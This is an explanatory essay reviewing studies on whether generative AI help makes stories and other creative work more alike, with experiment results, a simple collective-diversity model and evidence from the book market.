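For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) recruited people in Britain through a crowd-work website, without selecting them for writing skill. Each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Of the 293 writers in the analysis, 95 worked without AI, 100 could request one story idea from GPT-4, and 98 could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence plot summary, which writers couldn't paste into their stories. Of the writers who could request ideas, 88% did.

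Another 600 people then rated the stories on nine-point scales, before learning which writers had access to AI. Each story received about 12 ratings. The novelty score combined how novel, original and rare a story seemed, and the usefulness score combined how well the story seemed to suit its audience and how likely it seemed to become a published book.

| Change compared with no AI | One idea | Up to five ideas |
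|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Readers also found the stories in the five-idea group more enjoyable and better written, but not funnier.

The least creative writers gained the most. Before writing, everyone took the test that asks for ten unrelated words. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 10.7%, of usefulness by 11.5%, and of how well written the story was by up to 26.6%. This brought their stories level with those of the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

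Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. Stories written without AI scored about 90 out of 100, and stories written with AI scored only about 1% higher. Other researchers often quote increases of 10.7% and 8.9%, but these are percentages of the 8.1-point range between the lowest and highest scores in the group without AI. The increase was roughly half a standard deviation of the stories' scores, which suggests a noticeable but moderate loss of variety.

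The likely cause is that writers followed the ideas they received. Their stories were about 5% more similar to a GPT-4 idea than stories by people who had seen none were. The ideas for each topic also came from the same one-sentence prompt, so they were probably similar to each other.

### Why each writer can gain while the group loses

Suppose ten people would each write a story with a different plot, and readers would give each story 5 out of 10. A model then offers all ten the same plot, which would raise any of their stories to a 6. Each writer who accepts gains a point, whatever the others do. If all ten accept, the average rises to 6, but someone who reads all ten stories gets one plot instead of ten. The writers have no reason to refuse, because the loss of variety affects people who read many stories, not the writers themselves.

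Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which choices that make sense for each person leave the group worse off. But their experiment doesn't show that the group was worse off. Each rater read only six stories, drawn from all three conditions, so nobody judged a whole collection. Some readers might accept slightly more sameness in return for better stories.

The loss also depends on how many people use the model. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, define collective diversity as the average difference between two texts drawn at random from the group. If a share x of the group uses a model, then:

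collective diversity = (1 − x)² × D₀ + x² × D₁ + 2x(1 − x) × D₀₁

Suppose the average difference is 0.60 between two unassisted texts (D₀), 0.40 between two assisted texts (D₁), and 0.62 between an assisted text and an unassisted one (D₀₁).

| Share using the model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective diversity | 0.60 | 0.595 | 0.56 | 0.495 | 0.40 |

The first writers to use the model reduce the group's variety very little, because their stories still differ from most of the others. Four fifths of the loss comes after half the group has started using the model. A community of writers could therefore see little change for a long time and then lose variety quickly.

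### Who does which part of the work

Nguyen and colleagues tested several ways of dividing the writing between people and a model. They collected 2,200 stories of three to five sentences, each of which had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". About 1,800 people took part, and the main model was Qwen3-235B. Diversity fell most when the model's text was the final story. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model finished theirs. When the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the stories, diversity was slightly lower than when people worked alone.

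The researchers also tried a mixture of five models with many assigned personas. This increased diversity in most settings, and sometimes the most varied group was one in which only some people used AI.

The researchers simulated each level of use by mixing texts from separate groups. When people could choose whether to accept help, the diversity scores were very close to the simulated ones, but this check used scientific hypotheses rather than stories.

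*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (Hosanagar and Ahn, 2024) found a similar pattern in longer stories. In the study, 285 students wrote a 1,000-word story without AI and another the next day with ChatGPT 3.5. For the second story, one group let the model do the planning and writing and could only accept or reject its work. Another group planned the story themselves and left the drafting and editing to the model. A third worked with the model throughout. Stories from the model-led group were the most alike. *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article Hosanagar co-wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that the students who planned their own stories came closest to the variety of stories written without AI, and those who worked with the model throughout fell in between.

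The students who let the model lead lost variety without gaining quality. Ratings of how interesting their stories were fell from 4.96 to 4.72 out of 7. Tiredness may explain some of that drop, because every student wrote without AI first, but the overall quality of their stories also changed less favorably than in the group that worked with the model throughout. A bad division of labor can therefore reduce both quality and variety, rather than trading one for the other.

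Humor has received less attention. In the MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East article, Doshi, Hauser, Hosanagar and a colleague also describe an experiment modeled on the *New Yorker* caption contest. Captions became more alike when AI helped think of them. When people wrote the captions and AI only helped choose among them, they stayed about as varied as captions by people alone. AI raised average quality most when it helped with both.

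### Giving writers different ideas

Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, argue that Doshi and Hauser's result came from giving writers similar ideas. They had GPT-4o write 300 plots in the voices of ten invented personas. One was Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, whose plots included a floating hotel that drifts into space. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 83 out of 100, compared with 91 for plots GPT-4 wrote when given the original prompt repeatedly.

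They then repeated the story task with 97 writers. On Doshi and Hauser's measure, similarity was 90.6 without AI, 90.1 with one AI plot and 90.2 with up to five. The differences weren't statistically significant. The sample was a third the size of the original, but the estimates are precise enough to make an increase in similarity as large as the original one unlikely.

That is good evidence that varied ideas can prevent the loss, but weaker evidence about what caused the original loss, because Wan and Kalman used a newer model and had no group of writers who received the uniform ideas.

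Variety may even grow when people and models respond to each other's work over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks made up of people, AI or both produced stories over many rounds. Diversity fell by 0.034 in the AI-only networks and rose by 0.098 in the mixed networks, which ended with the most varied stories of the three.

### The average effect and whether it lasts

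*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026) combines 19 studies of people working with AI on writing, ideas and other creative tasks. It finds a small average increase in similarity of 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a random assisted work would score higher than a random unassisted one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. A longer version, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), reports larger effects when people had to find ideas for a specific problem than when the task was very open.

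The difference in variety is larger when a model writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which each human essay added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as a GPT-4 essay did.

People's ideas may stay more alike even after they stop using a model. In a seven-day experiment with a follow-up 30 days later, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (*When ChatGPT is gone*, 2024) found that participants' gains in creativity disappeared once they stopped using ChatGPT, but their ideas remained more alike. The participants weren't writing fiction, and nobody seems to have run a similar test with stories or jokes.

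### The argument for cultural harm

Some researchers fear that these small effects will add up to a narrower culture. They argue that texts written with models are more alike, that many writers use models, and that writers and editors don't restore the lost variety, so readers find a narrower range of stories.

**In experiments, assisted texts are more alike on average.** Ordinary users don't all send the same prompt. They bring their own characters and settings, reject suggestions and ask again, which should make the help more varied. Different prompts may not remove the problem entirely, because Thennal D K and Hatzel found that models' stories stayed closer to each other than to people's even when they compared stories from three different prompts. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in work such as essays and visual art from before and after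 AI tools became common. That finding is tentative and rests on few studies, according to Dolan's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (2026). The size of the effect in published fiction is unknown.

**Many writers use AI assistance**, and the evidence for this is strong. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, cite a 2025 survey in which 45% of 1,229 authors used AI to assist with their work. In a revised version, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), they found AI text in more than half of the books, including nonfiction, released on Amazon in 2025. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, ran a detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels from 2023 to 2026. It classified more than a quarter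 of the text as AI-written in 20% of the novels, and a smaller share in another 17%.

But an author can use AI without taking its ideas, for example by inventing the whole plot and using a model only to smooth sentences. An author who takes a plot from a model but writes every sentence would pass the detector. Writers who do this are closer to the people in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, and nobody knows how common they are.

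**Writers and editors do not fully restore the variety.** When people edited the model's drafts in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, they restored only some of the variety. Self-published books often have no editor who could restore more. Traditional publishers reject books, but not necessarily for being too similar to others. Russell and colleagues report that Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in 2026 after a detector flagged about 78% of it as AI-generated. The objection in that case was to the apparent use of AI.

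The evidence comes mostly from students and crowd workers who were given a short task and no reward for being different. Professional writers have reputations to protect, and the comedians who tried writing with models complained that the material was bland. An editor who reads hundreds of submissions can also notice when several share a plot, which no single author could. Applying these results to professional writing is probably the weakest part of the argument, because no experiment has followed assisted stories through professional revision and selection.

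**Readers meet a narrower range.** NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) reports that monthly e-book releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 in 2020–22 to over 300,000 by late 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel, quoted in Conversable Economist's *How Is AI Affecting the Quantity and Quality of New Books* (2026), found that the number and quality of human-written books stayed stable. Adding similar books can lower a catalog's average diversity without removing anything from it. For example, if 200 books with the same plot join 100 books that each have a different plot, the chance that two random books share a plot rises from zero to 44%.

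The variety readers encounter therefore depends on which books they find and buy. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with substantial AI text accounted for about 20% of sales in their sample by the second quarter of 2026, up from almost none in early 2023, and were taking a growing share of the top sales ranks. The researchers didn't compare plots. Among top-selling books, they found that those with substantial AI text shared more rare phrases with existing books, but this measures originality rather than variety.

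Human publishing also follows formulas, and many readers of romance or crime novels come back for the same tropes, so some may not miss the lost variety. But a formula leaves room for different characters, settings and jokes, and models could narrow those too. Doshi and Hauser gave assisted and unassisted writers the same adventure topics, and the unassisted writers' stories were more varied. A fair test in the market would compare assisted and unassisted novels in the same genre.

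### From experiments to forecasts

Predictions of cultural harm go well beyond these measurements. In *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Grimmett describes a March 2026 opinion paper warning that unchecked homogenization could reduce humanity's collective wisdom and ability to adapt. Li and colleagues also name growing similarity among writers as a risk, but did not measure it. Doshi and Hauser predict a downward spiral in which writers turn to AI more often as they see its benefits, but each person in their experiment wrote only one story.

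Falling income could also lead human authors to give up writing, which would shrink the range of available books. Among novels with no detected AI text, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per book in the first months of sale fell in seven of eight genres between the 2023 and 2025 releases. It rose by 35% in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural and horror books and is where AI text appeared latest. This pattern is consistent with AI books taking sales from human ones, though other changes in the market could have contributed. Reimers and Waldfogel find that authors who were already active have so far kept up their output of books without AI text.

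Readers may also get stories from a model instead of an author. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) describes a fan fiction writer who released a chapter every two weeks and learned that a devoted reader was putting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next while waiting. Studies of the book market miss these private stories because they are never sold.

Ghafouri (2025) is more hopeful, arguing in *A Theory of Information, Variation* that the flattening of knowledge within specialized fields is only a first stage, after which people could combine ideas across fields more easily. The theory is about knowledge in general, and the second stage depends on people using the tools to explore instead of accepting the first answer.
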